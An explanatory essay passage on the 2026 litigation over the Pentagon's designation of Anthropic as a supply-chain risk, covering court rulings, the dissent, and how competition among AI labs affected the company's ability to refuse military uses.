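Even with another supplier, the Department of War did not switch from Claude immediately. It required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that American forces were using Claude in the conflict with Iran at the time.

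Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally imposed sweeping penalties on the company for criticising it. She noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that a military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential product. His concern is reasonable, but it is stronger when the department has only one supplier than when it can end the contract and use another.

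On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts. The law does not require bad intentions, since it concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling applies to work for the Defense Department and does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

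The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that officials could now use the label against any contractor that enforced restrictions they disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that a software company might also count as a risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude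 for war activities (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

Because the government had several suppliers, it could reject Anthropic's terms and still get advanced AI. This also made Anthropic's refusal less effective, since the refusal changed which company supplied the military more than it changed what the military could do. Competition gives even less protection if every supplier has to accept the same terms. In January 2026 Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

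Anthropic could afford to refuse because it had other customers. The company says the label has lost it billions of dollars in business, but the appeals judges pointed out that its reported value had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion, and investors bought its shares in record amounts in November. A lab that sold only to the government would have found it harder to survive the same decision.

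If Anthropic had been the country's only frontier lab, the Pentagon could not have replaced it within hours. It would have had to accept the company's two restrictions, do without the best AI, or force the company to comply. Hegseth threatened to use force of law even though he had other labs to turn to, so a government with no other lab would probably be quicker to use it. In a single national project, no separate company could refuse the government's demands. Employees who objected could resign, but they could not do the same work at another American lab because none would have the chips.
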